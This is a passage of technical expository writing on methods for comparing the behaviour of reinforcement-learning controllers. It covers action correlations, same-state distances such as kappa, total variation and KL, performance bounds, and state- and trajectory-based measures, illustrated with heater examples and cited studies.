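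Hussing and colleagues, by contrast, consider the states that a controller reaches part of its behaviour, since a robot with a different gait passes through different positions. An engineer who agrees can accept a correlation that mixes rules and states, provided nobody reads it as a measure of the rules alone. To isolate the rules, the engineer has to give both controllers identical states.

Sometimes replaying a controller's recorded actions is enough to reproduce most of its performance. In a physical flow experiment, *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) recorded a controller's actions and replayed each sequence five times without sensor readings. Under carefully matched conditions, the replays changed the drag by about as much on average as the live controller did, although the live controller was slightly better at increasing drag. In a setting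 this repeatable, two controllers with nearly the same action series should perform about equally well. The paper cautions that the result does not show that feedback is irrelevant. A replay would soon go wrong in a room with changing weather.

A stochastic controller chooses its actions randomly, so two runs from the same start can differ. If the correlation between those runs were r = 0.8, as it might be, a correlation of 0.78 with another controller would be about as high as anyone could expect.

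### What applied studies report

Few published studies correlate the actions of controllers trained on different rewards. Applied studies that vary the reward usually compare outcomes or describe each controller's actions separately. Action correlation is best treated as an informal diagnostic, because there is no agreed threshold for calling two controllers similar and no standard choice of lags or baseline.

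In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) come fairly close to correlating controllers' actions over a rollout. They trained agents to steer a simple model of the climate and the economy. At each step an agent could make renewable energy cheaper, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. One reward function favoured staying far from environmental and economic limits, another also penalised intervening, and a third scored only success or failure. Under all three, 75% of the agents' first 50 actions combined both measures and 25% only made renewables cheaper. The rewards made a difference later, when the agent penalised for intervening did nothing as often as it could.

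These shares leave out the order of the actions. Two agents could each slow growth in 75% of the steps but not in the same steps. One could check this by recording each agent's use of each measure as a series of ones and zeros, then correlating the two agents' series for slowing growth. The series for renewables would not help in the first 50 steps, because every action included that measure and the series is therefore constant. Wolf and colleagues suspect that the early similarity between the agents reflects a bottleneck in the environment, which would make it similar to the effect of the shared daily cycle.

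Other studies use measures that ignore timing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on several rewards and found little difference in how long they kept an electricity grid running. It also counted how many different actions each agent used. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) compared three learning algorithms for indoor comfort by the size of their temperature adjustments and how often they switched action. Both measures differed significantly, and the paper concludes that the controllers had learned fundamentally different policies. That inference is reasonable, but equal values would not show that two controllers behaved alike, since they could switch equally often at different times.

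Correlating two controllers' actions would be most useful when their scores are nearly equal. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, controllers trained on four types of reward all came close to the best possible drag reduction.

Correlating the controllers' actions could also help explain a difference in outcomes. Nweye and colleagues varied a penalty for cooling a building below its target temperature. Raising the penalty from 1 to 12 cut electricity use by 12%, from 384.8 to 338.1 kWh, and nearly doubled discomfort, from 201.8 to 399.6 degree-hours. The heat pump could have produced these totals by running at 12% less power in every hour or by moving its cooling to different hours. The correlation between the two controllers' actions would be 1 in the first case and lower in the second.

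## Comparing the actions two controllers choose in the same states

Same-state comparison avoids the drift between matched rollouts by fixing the states in advance. Evaluators collect a set of states, called a *state bank*, give each state to both controllers and compare the two actions. Neither controller's action affects which state comes next, so an early disagreement does not change the rest of the comparison.

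Of the two heaters, one uses 0.2 of full power per degree below 20 °C and the other uses 0.1. Testing both at the same set of temperatures would show this ratio of one half, which feedback had hidden.

The method works because a neural network returns an action for any input of the right form, even a state the controller has never reached. Stork and colleagues relied on this when they compared agents on states that only one of them had visited. The engineer must be able to query both controllers, so recordings alone are not enough. If a controller also uses information from earlier steps, each entry in the bank must include the recent history. One of the programs in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, for example, uses a value from the previous step as well as the current readings.

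The engineer then averages the differences over the bank:

distance = (1/N) × Σ d(A(sᵢ), B(sᵢ))

where N is the number of states, A(sᵢ) and B(sᵢ) are the actions that the two controllers choose in state sᵢ, and d measures how far apart two actions are. The result depends on the choice of d and on the choice of states.

### Controllers that choose one action in each state

When the actions are separate options, such as on and off, the simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of states in which both controllers choose the same action. It can be high by chance if both controllers use one action most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

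κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two controllers each turn a heater on in 90% of the states and off in 10%, and they choose the same action in 85%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose on in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the states and off in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree in 82%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance, is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Both controllers choose off in only 2.5% of the states, so each chooses on in three-quarters of the states where the other chooses off.

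The agreement expected by chance also matters when it is lower. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight controllers from different seeds to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, then summarised each one as a set of if-then rules. On average, two sets shared 56% of their combined rules. But on fresh states the controllers chose the same push only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. If each controller pushes left half the time, that rate gives a kappa of about 0.03.

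Like the correlation coefficient, kappa is undefined if both heaters are on in every state, so the agreement rate should appear beside it.

When actions are continuous, two controllers almost never choose the same number. The engineer can count how often their actions come within a tolerance, or use the mean absolute difference, as for rollouts. A correlation across the bank is not enough, because it can be high even when the actions differ in level. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) constructs two policies for different rewards from the same logged data. Their actions set an average price per night, a number of promotions and a spread of prices. On states held back for testing, the correlations between the two policies' actions were 0.9999, 0.974 and 0.999, yet the actions differed on average by 7.73, 1.71 and 4.25 in their original units. The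 policies respond to circumstances in nearly the same way but at different levels, and guests would notice the difference in price.

More complicated actions need a distance designed for them. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct a hidden game-playing program from its moves. A model writes a copy of the program, and the benchmark compares the actions of the copy and the original in the same states. Each of the five games has its own distance between actions, from 0 to 1.

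| Game | Action | Distance between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 |
| Halite | A command for each of many cells | Share of commanded cells that differ |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 between folding and anything else, otherwise the gap in the amount bet, on a log scale |
| RoboCode | Speed, three turning rates and firepower | Average gap, each divided by its range |
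| RobotRumble | Move or attack, with a direction, for each unit | 0.5 for a wrong direction, 1 for a wrong type, averaged over units |

The log scale in poker gives more weight to differences between small bets. For a player with 1,000 chips, raises of 10 and 50 chips are 0.22 apart, while raises of 500 and 550 are 0.01 apart. For BattleSnake, Rahmani and colleagues decided against counting a turn to the side as a smaller error than a reversal, because a given direction can be the best move on one board and fatal on another.

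Each distance reflects a judgement about which differences matter, but there is some evidence that the distances capture something useful. In a further experiment, language models wrote programs to beat the hidden programs. The models' programs won more often when the models could read the reconstructed copy than when they had only the rules of the game, and most often when they could read the original code. However, the experiment used the most faithfully copied programs, so a rougher copy might help less.

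### Controllers that choose at random

With stochastic controllers, the engineer can compare the probabilities of the actions. Suppose that in some state heater p switches on with probability 0.9 and heater q with probability 0.6. Four common measures of the difference are

total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Jensen–Shannon divergence: JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

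Hellinger distance: H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) × q(a)))

where each sum runs over the possible actions a. The values below use natural logarithms for KL and base-2 logarithms for Jensen–Shannon, which give it a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Value for p and q | Range | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | Separate actions, and guarantees about scores |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.09 | 0 to 1 | Policies that may rule out some actions |
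| Hellinger | 0.26 | 0 to 1 | Whole sequences of actions |
| KL | 0.23, or 0.31 from q to p | 0 to infinity | Policies that give every action some probability |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two controllers give to any set of actions. An engineer who cannot read the probabilities can estimate them by sampling. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) draws repeated actions from each agent in each state of a shared pool and compares the resulting frequencies. Small samples exaggerate the distance. Two identical heaters that each switch on half the time will appear about 0.18 apart, on average, if the engineer draws ten actions from each.

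Total variation can also stay the same when the probabilities change. Suppose a heater chooses full power, half power and off with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its total variation is 0.4 both from a heater with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and from one with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergences are 0.12 and 0.15. *HyperMARL* (2024) prefers the square root of this divergence for a similar reason. The square root is a metric, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. *JSON-Bag* (2025) averages it over a set of game states to get a distance between two game-playing agents. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation, so if the divergence is large, the total variation must be too.

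The Hellinger distance is convenient for sequences because the sum inside it multiplies across independent decisions. For heaters p and q, the sum is 0.935 for one decision and 0.935¹⁰, or about 0.51, for ten. For deterministic controllers in the same environment, the squared distance between whole trajectories is the probability that a rollout passes through at least one state where the two controllers disagree, as *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If they disagree in only one state and 30% of rollouts reach it, the squared distance is 0.3.

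KL divergence is common in reinforcement learning, partly because many training algorithms already compute it. It measures how surprising p's actions would be to someone who expected q's, so swapping p and q can change its value. It becomes infinite if p ever takes an action that q never takes. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) gives an example in which KL can't distinguish two quite different pairs of policies because it is infinite for both.

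With continuous actions, KL also depends heavily on how random the policies are. Many controllers draw each action from a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If two of them have the same σ in some state,

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

If the means differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2 when σ = 0.05 and 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 when σ = 0.5. It is a hundred times smaller in the second case, although the average actions are equally far apart. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) therefore uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, that distance is 0.1 for both values of σ.

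This effect matters for methods that use randomness to make controllers more alike. Hussing and colleagues make action choices more random during training where estimates of future return are uncertain, and report KL divergences between training runs up to a hundred times smaller. Wider action distributions alone could produce some of that reduction. The paper's comparison of the positions the simulated robots pass through is better evidence that the behaviour itself became more alike.

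*Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that measures like these cannot compare agents with different kinds of action. The engineer first has to convert the actions to a common quantity, such as the heat each would deliver.

### The policy similarity metric

One measure has a name that suggests it belongs in this list, but it compares something else. The *policy similarity metric* of Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, is a distance between two states. It is small if the best behaviour is similar in both states and stays similar afterwards:

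d(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ × W(next states from x, next states from y)

Here π* is the best policy and γ is the discount factor. DIST is the total variation distance when actions are discrete, and the absolute difference between average actions when they are continuous. W is a Wasserstein distance that uses d itself to measure how far apart the next states are.

The metric helps an agent generalise. In one task, an agent has to jump over an obstacle after training on only some obstacle positions and floor heights. The metric treats two moments as similar if the agent should jump in both, even when the pictures look different. It compares different states under one fixed standard of behaviour, so it cannot show whether heaters C and D follow different rules.

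### Choosing the state bank

The choice of states usually matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose heaters C and D, whose rewards penalise energy use differently, disagree only on mild afternoons before cold evenings. Their agreement rate is 98% if such afternoons make up 2% of the bank, and zero if the bank contains only such afternoons. Readers therefore need a description of the bank to interpret an agreement rate.

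A natural choice is to compare the controllers in the states that controller A visits. This tests whether B would act as A does in the situations A creates, which is useful when, for example, B is meant to copy A. In *RevengeBench*, the hidden program plays the game and the copy only has to choose an action in the states that arise. Rahmani and colleagues chose this setup so that a copy could not score well by steering the game towards states where the right action is easy to guess.

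A bank of A's states leaves out the states that only B reaches when it is in control. If B lets the room get colder than A ever does, the bank doesn't show how B behaves at those temperatures. An engineer who is about to install B should add states from B's own runs.

A mixture treats the two controllers equally. Hussing and colleagues define their reference distribution as the average of the states that an algorithm's controllers visit, each weighted by the time spent there. The drawback, they point out, is that the bank then depends on the controllers, so two algorithms may have the same average disagreement but over different sets of states.

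Testing controllers in random states can reveal behaviour that rarely appears in normal operation. But randomly chosen temperatures and times might include a room at 35 °C on a January night. Neither heating controller needed to learn a sensible action for that state, so a disagreement there may be uninformative.

Logged data from the real system are realistic and easy to get, since the engineer doesn't have to run a new controller to collect them. But they include only states that occurred under the controller running at the time, so if that controller never let the building get cold, the log contains no states with cold rooms.

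Stork and colleagues tried several of these options in 2020. They compared 43 agents in a small maze and several thousand that balanced a pendulum, and measured how strongly the distance between two agents' actions correlated with the difference in their rewards. In the maze, the correlation was 0.27 with random states and 0.29 with all known states. It rose to 0.62 with the states that either agent had visited, and to 0.72 with only one agent's states. With the pendulum, the states of both agents gave the highest correlation, 0.45, compared with 0.34 to 0.36 for the other options they could compute.

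Their explanation is that agents act more or less at random in states they have never visited, which adds noise. Even the best maze agent would have walked into a wall if placed in certain squares off its usual route. This is a good argument against filling a bank with unfamiliar states. The correlation itself is a weaker guide, because engineers often compare actions to find differences that the rewards do not show.

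In the pendulum task, the measured difference between two agents also depended on whose rollouts supplied the states. Stork and colleagues compared the best agent with the one ranked 1,000th. The two chose different actions in 33% of states from the best agent's rollouts, 24% from the 2,000th-ranked agent's, and only 4% from the 3,500th-ranked agent's. That last agent probably drove the cart straight to the edge of its track, so skill made a difference in few of its states.

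An engineer can also look for states where disagreement is likely. In *RevengeBench*, a language model can write opponents meant to force the hidden program into situations that would expose errors in the copy. This improved the best copy in 16 of 20 cases, covering four models in five games each. The average improvement was small, 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the stronger models benefited most. A bank of states built this way is useful for finding differences, but it overstates how common they are.

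If a bank of states combines several sources, the results should appear separately for each source as well as together. As with correlations, bootstrapping over whole rollouts is safer, because 400 states from four rollouts contain much less information than 400 states from different days.

### From similar actions to similar scores

If two controllers choose similar actions in every state, their scores cannot be too far apart. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total variation between the two policies is at most ε in every state. Then

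difference in expected return ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²

The square appears because small differences in action accumulate. *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (2023) includes a standard result that limits the drift between the states of two policies to ε × γ/(1 − γ) in total variation. Adding ε for the difference in the actions themselves limits the difference between the two occupancy measures over states and actions to ε/(1 − γ). Converting occupancy into expected return divides by (1 − γ) again, which gives the square.

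With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, the same as the highest possible return, 1 / (1 − 0.99). The bound therefore allows one controller to have the best possible score and another the worst, even if their action probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. The bound is more useful over short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 1 and the highest possible return is 10.

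Two controllers that almost always choose the same actions can still earn very different returns, so the guarantee's weakness is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until someone switches it off for good. Controller A never touches the switch, and controller B presses it with probability 0.01 at each step. The total variation distance between their action choices is only 0.01, but with γ = 0.99, A's expected return is 100 and B's is about 50.

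*Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) proves a similar limit on the drift in states that requires only the *average* total variation over one policy's states to be small. A small average over random states doesn't guarantee this limit, which is a reason to include A's own states in the bank, weighted according to the discount factor.

The bound is of little use for deterministic controllers with continuous actions. If one heater controller always sets the power to 0.50 and another always sets it to 0.51, the total variation between them is 1, the maximum, because they never choose the same action. A useful guarantee would also require the assumption that similar actions have similar effects.

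*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) states a bound that depends on ε² instead of ε. This bound would be much tighter when ε is small, but it cannot hold in general. If one early decision determines the whole return, a controller that gets it wrong with probability ε loses a share ε of the return on average, which is more than any fixed multiple of ε² when ε is small enough.

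Controllers with equal scores can choose different actions, so the converse of the original bound does not hold. This can happen whenever the reward ignores a difference in behaviour, as with the two delivery robots that pass a pillar on opposite sides. In the maze of Stork and colleagues, two agents tied for first place but chose different actions in 5 of the 22 known positions. One of them differed from the 13th-ranked agent, which was much worse, in only 4.

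Yu proposes a stricter test, which measures the largest gap between the two controllers' expected scores under any rule that scores each trajectory from 0 to 1. Yu proves that this gap equals the total variation distance between the two controllers' trajectory distributions. Even if the gap is zero, the controllers may choose different actions in states that neither reaches.

A same-state distance can also be small when two controllers do very different things. In an example from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, two policies disagree only in the starting state but follow separate paths from there. Counting disagreements over the states they visit gives a distance of 1/8. Removing drift makes the rules easier to compare, but the measurement then leaves out the consequences of a disagreement.

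### Two studies of trained controllers

In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) used a same-state comparison to check a reward function learned from demonstrations. Their method gives high rewards to states and actions that an expert often visits. For a task in which a simulated robot hand opens a door, they used the same algorithm to train one controller on the true reward and another on the learned reward. The controllers' average scores were close, at 96.97 and 98.40 on a scale where 100 is the expert's level.

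Azad and colleagues then gave both controllers the observations from 50 logged trajectories and plotted their actions, with one graph per action dimension. The curves matched closely, and they concluded that the two rewards lead to similar behaviour. They did not give a numerical distance, so the reader has to judge the similarity by eye.

The bank also makes agreement more likely because its trajectories came from the dataset on which both controllers had trained. Algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset tend to keep a controller close to the actions in it, so two such controllers might agree on that data whatever their rewards. Comparing them on states from their own rollouts would be a harder test. Another useful comparison would be a controller that imitates the expert without using any reward. If its actions matched just as well, the agreement would show little about the learned reward.

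*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* compares three controllers that use jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a flow. Two are neural networks, one trained with PPO and the other with SAC. The third is a heuristic, a short program that an AI coding agent wrote in a form engineers can read. The paper compares the controllers' actions, which range from −1 to 1, in the same 400 states. These states come from random trajectories, rollouts of the heuristic and the trained networks, and simulations that mixed the policies.

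| Pair | Mean absolute difference | States with actions within 0.05 | Stable in longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC | 0.1728 | – | SAC only |
| PPO and heuristic | 0.2852 | 21.75% | Heuristic only |
| SAC and heuristic | 0.3406 | 14.5% | Both |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers ran each controller for 400 steps, compared with 80 in a training episode. The PPO controller lost stability shortly after step 80, while SAC and the heuristic stayed stable to the end. The two controllers with the most similar actions therefore differed in stability, while the two with the least similar actions both stayed stable. This shows that a small average difference in actions does not guarantee similar stability, though three controllers on one task cannot show how often this happens.

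PPO and the heuristic chose more similar actions once the flow had settled than during the first part of an episode, and their actions differed more in states far from those that trained controllers normally reach. The paper interprets this to mean that the two have learned compatible ways of controlling the flow and differ mainly in how they extrapolate to unfamiliar states. That fits the PPO controller's later failure, although the averages could not have predicted it. A more direct test would compare the commands of PPO, SAC and the heuristic in states from the PPO controller's own rollouts after step 80, as it begins to lose control.

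## Comparing the states and trajectories that controllers produce

Suppose a room has two identical electric heaters, one on the left wall and one on the right. One controller uses only the left heater and another uses only the right, always at the same power. In a same-state comparison, the controllers would disagree whenever the room needs heat, but the temperature would be the same under both. Someone who cares about what happens in the room would count them as equivalent. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) ask in a footnote to *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* whether, from an outside observer's point of view, an agent has acted at all if its action has no effect on the environment.

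### Distances between occupancy measures

Total variation can compare occupancy measures, the shares of time spent in each state, just as it compares action probabilities:

TV(ρA, ρB) = ½ × Σ |ρA(s) − ρB(s)|

Over their four days, heater B had 24 more comfortable hours than heater A, 32 fewer chilly hours and 8 more freezing hours. The distance is ½ × (24 + 32 + 8) / 96, or one third, so a third of A's hours would have to change category for its totals to match B's.

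Total variation treats a chilly hour that becomes freezing the same as one that becomes comfortable. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how much each hour's temperature has to change. If comfortable hours are at 20 °C, the smallest total change that matches B's record cools 8 of A's chilly hours by 15 °C and warms 24 of them by 5 °C. The total is 240 degree-hours over 96 hours, an average of 2.5 °C. The 8 hours that become freezing are a quarter of the hours that change, but they account for half the total.

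Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the Wasserstein distance is especially useful when two controllers rarely visit the same states. If one heater holds a room at exactly 19 °C and another at 20 °C, the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Both would stay the same if the second heater held the room at 30 °C, but the Wasserstein distance would rise from 1 °C to 11 °C. However, someone has to choose how to measure the distance between states. In a room where water pipes could freeze, 1 °C and −1 °C might need to be treated as much further apart than 21 °C and 19 °C.

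Neither distance depends on the order of the hours, which is why Zhu and colleagues call such a record a "bag of states". A heater that keeps the room comfortable for twelve hours and then chilly for twelve has the same share of hours in each state as one that alternates every hour.

The distance also depends on what the state includes. Heaters B and E freeze the room at different times on the fourth day, but the distance between their temperature shares is zero because the shares don't include timing. If the state includes the hour of the day, and the two heaters otherwise match, 16 of the 96 hours differ and the distance is one sixth.

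### How small differences in action compound

Comparing the distributions of whole trajectories takes the order of events into account. Even controllers that nearly always agree can produce very different trajectories over a long rollout. Suppose two controllers have a 0.02 chance of choosing different actions at each step. The chance that they choose different actions at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

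| Steps | 1 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having parted | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the training method of that name, derives the general formula by imagining that both controllers run from the same random seed. If the total variation between their action probabilities is at most α in every state, one can arrange the random draws so that they choose the same action for at least a share 1 − α of seeds. As long as they have agreed so far, they are in the same state, so the same limit applies to the next step. The chance that they have parted within t steps is therefore at most

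1 − (1 − α)ᵗ

Yu uses a similar argument to show that the total variation between the two trajectory distributions cannot exceed this number either. Many pairs of controllers stay well below this limit, but some reach it. Suppose controller A never presses a certain button, controller B presses it with probability 0.02 at every step, and the button does nothing. After 100 steps the trajectory distributions are 0.87 apart, because a trajectory includes the actions, while the occupancy measures over states and actions are only 0.02 apart.

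Two controllers can therefore have a trajectory distance near 1 and still end up in the same place. Their runs stay apart if the button switches a machine off for good, but can soon meet again if the only difference is an extra hour of heating, because the warmth fades. *MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on how long two linked runs take to reach the same state again, and allows for them to separate again afterwards.

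To measure how far apart two controllers get, *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) takes the largest gap between their states during a rollout and averages it over many pairs of rollouts:

distance = E[max over t of ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖]

Both rollouts in a pair start in the same state, but their later randomness is independent. In a noisy environment, even a controller compared with itself would therefore have a distance above zero.

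### Different actions, the same states

The opposite case, in which the actions differ constantly and the states do not, follows from a general rule called the *data-processing inequality*. Han and colleagues apply it to two policies that start from the same state:

TV(next states) ≤ TV(actions)

If two controllers in the same state have identical action probabilities, their probabilities for the next state are also identical. Different actions can also have the same result, as with the left and right heaters. This comparison covers only a single step, and differences can still compound over many steps.

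Kanervisto and colleagues showed both effects with pairs of agents on grids. On a grid of 25 squares, they made the moves increasingly random until the two agents wandered in much the same way. The distance between the states they visited shrank, while the distance between their chosen actions stayed the same. On another grid, which had a wall with a doorway, the two agents' rules were almost identical, so the distance between their actions was small. But only one agent went through the doorway, so the distance between visited states was large until random moves began to carry the other agent through as well.

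### The largest gap that any score could show

The distance between trajectory distributions also sets the limit for any comparison of scores, as Yu showed in August 2026. With U standing for any rule that scores a trajectory from 0 to 1,

max over U of |E_A[U] − E_B[U]| = TV(P_A, P_B)

The argument is short. If there are finitely many possible trajectories τ, the gap in expected score is

Σ U(τ) × (P_A(τ) − P_B(τ))

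This sum is largest when every trajectory that is more likely under A scores 1 and all the others score 0. The sum is then the extra probability that those trajectories have under A, which is the total variation. A score between 0 and 1 could only shrink a positive term or add a negative one, so no graded score gives a larger sum than the best yes-or-no score. In the button example, the best score is 1 if the controller ever presses the button and 0 otherwise, which averages 0 under A and 0.87 under B.

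This identity is a standard fact about probability distributions, and Yu proves it in one step. Because of it, a distance of 0.05 means that the controllers' success rates differ by at most 5 percentage points on any test, including tests nobody has thought of yet. For heaters B and E, the maximum takes into account scores such as whether the room froze at midday, which their reward did not measure.

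The distance is hard to estimate for the same reason, since an engineer cannot try every score. With two actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences, or about 10³⁰. Two batches of rollouts from a controller that acts at random would almost never share a trajectory, so comparing trajectory frequencies would put the controller at a distance of nearly 1 from itself. Yu's theory concerns the true distributions and gives no bound on how many rollouts an estimate would need.

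A lower limit is easier to find, because the gap under any one score is a lower limit. For example, an engineer can train a classifier to guess which controller produced a recording, then test it on new recordings. With equal numbers from each controller, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2, so a true accuracy of 80% means that the distance is at least 0.6. An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because a better classifier might tell the controllers apart.

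Distances between occupancy measures take less data to estimate. *AutoQD* turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the state and action variables. It takes the discounted average of these lists over each controller's rollouts, then measures the straight-line distance between two controllers' averages. This distance approximates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical. The probability of a given error falls exponentially as the number of rollouts and the length of the list increase. The user has to choose how close two states must be to count as similar.

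### Actions, influence and value

*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) sorts such comparisons into three levels. At each level, the engineer picks a set of states, measures a distance in each state and averages the distances.

| Level | What the metric compares from each state | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Probabilities of the actions | Limiting how far each training update changes a policy |
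| Influence | Probabilities of the next state | Searching for policies that behave differently |
| Value | Distributions of the return | Predicting the returns of unfamiliar policies |

The influence level still starts both controllers from the same state and compares them one step ahead, so it does not measure the drift that builds up over a rollout. An appendix adds a version based on the states each policy visits from the start.

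Zhang and colleagues prove that policies with the same actions in every state have the same influence, and that policies with the same influence have the same value. The converses do not hold, so comparing influence ignores more differences than comparing actions, and comparing value ignores still more. The second result requires a reward that depends only on the state. Zhang and colleagues consider other rewards a minority, but any reward with an energy term can be one. Under such a reward, if the right-hand heater wasted electricity, the returns would differ even though the two rooms were equally warm. Adding an electricity meter's reading to the state would make the second result hold again.

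On small grids, including the doorway, the action metric could miss a difference in where two policies went, and the value metric could miss a difference between two equally good routes. The influence metric separated the policies in every case, but no level was best for every purpose. In the hardest prediction test, the researchers trained a model on the worst-performing 20% of a set of lunar-lander policies and predicted the returns of the rest. The average error was 0.047 using value descriptions of the policies, 0.091 using influence and 0.137 using action. Value unsurprisingly works best for predicting returns, but an engineer looking for differences that don't show up in returns has more reason to use the other two levels.

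### Describing controllers by the states they visit

Kanervisto and colleagues developed a way to compare thousands of controllers by their visited states, using a technique from speaker recognition. They pool the states that all the controllers visit and fit overlapping bell-shaped clusters to them, 64 in the main experiments. Then they adjust the clusters to each controller in turn. The centre of each cluster moves towards the average of the controller's own states there, by the fraction

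n / (n + 16)

where n is the number of the controller's states in that cluster. With 16 states the centre moves halfway, and with 144 it moves 90% of the way. The adjusted centres, joined into one long list, form the controller's *policy supervector*. The distance between two controllers is a weighted sum of the squared differences between their centres.

To test the method, the researchers trained three PPO agents on each of five control tasks and saved 100 versions of each agent during training. They compared these versions using 10 to 100 rollouts each. With few rollouts, supervectors gave more stable distances than a single bell curve or a trained classifier. Dividing each state variable into ten ranges and counting visits to each combination of ranges also worked on the simpler tasks. But a two-legged walker with 24 state variables has 10²⁴ combinations, and that experiment exhausted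 the computer's 64 GB of memory.

The researchers then mapped about 30,000 saved policies from four training algorithms. The two evolutionary algorithms, which try random changes, covered a wide area of the map. On the harder tasks, A2C runs formed small clouds and PPO runs formed thin trails, which suggests that each PPO update changed behaviour only slightly.

Supervectors barely reflect how much time a controller spends in each cluster. With 1,000 states in a cluster, the centre moves 98% of the way to the controller's average, and with 5,000 it moves 99.7%. Two heaters could therefore have nearly identical supervectors even if one leaves the room cold five times as often. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could also adjust the weight of each cluster, which would address this. They judged the distances partly by their correlation with differences in return, which is as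 weak a guide here as it was for the maze agents of Stork and colleagues.

### Stability and controllability

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, studies how a controlled system moves instead of where it spends its time. Koopman operator theory describes a nonlinear system with linear equations by extending its state with additional quantities. Redman adds the last few states to the current one and fits the model

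zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B uₜ

to each controller's recordings, where z is the extended state, u is the action, and A and B are matrices. The physics of a task is the same for every controller, so the fitted matrices differ because the controllers put the system through different motions.

Redman extracts two numbers from the matrices. The first is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, which shows whether a pattern of motion lasts. The pattern persists if the size is 1, shrinks to about a third in ten steps if it is 0.9, and grows if it is above 1. The second, *controllability*, is the share of independent directions in the extended state that the actions can influence.

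The study covers three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a two-link arm above a line, and landing a spacecraft. Redman trained 25 controllers with PPO and 25 with A2C on each task and recorded 100 new trials from each controller at regular intervals.

On the pole task, the A2C controllers' reward hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs, but towards the end of that period their motion became more stable and their controllability rose. Redman trained them for another 1,000 epochs, and by epoch 1,600 the reward had improved greatly. On the arm task, the PPO and A2C controllers had similar rewards after 6,000 epochs but very different controllability.

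The arm result is direct evidence that movement can differ even when scores are equal. The evidence that these numbers can be used to forecast improvement is weaker because it comes from one algorithm on one task. Interpreting the numbers also requires knowing the task. A falling eigenvalue accompanied better balance on the pole task, but on the arm task it meant that the motion faded faster, which suits a single upward swing. The published results average over 25 training runs, so they compare PPO with A2C rather than individual controllers. All three tasks had a small set of possible actions, fully visible states and no randomness in the physics.

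### Objections to comparing states

These comparisons depend on how someone chooses to summarise the state. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task, and a distance that weights them all equally may mainly measure changes in the light. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest recording a robot's position instead, or training a network to compress the images. *AutoQD* warns that summaries chosen by hand, such as how often a walking robot's feet touch the ground, can miss other differences in behaviour. Its random features remove the need to pick features by hand, but the scale of each variable still affects the result. For example, a distance that counts one degree the same as one hour will change if someone converts the hours to minutes. Choosing the summary before seeing the results, and repeating the comparison with a second summary, makes it harder to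 pick one that gives the desired answer.

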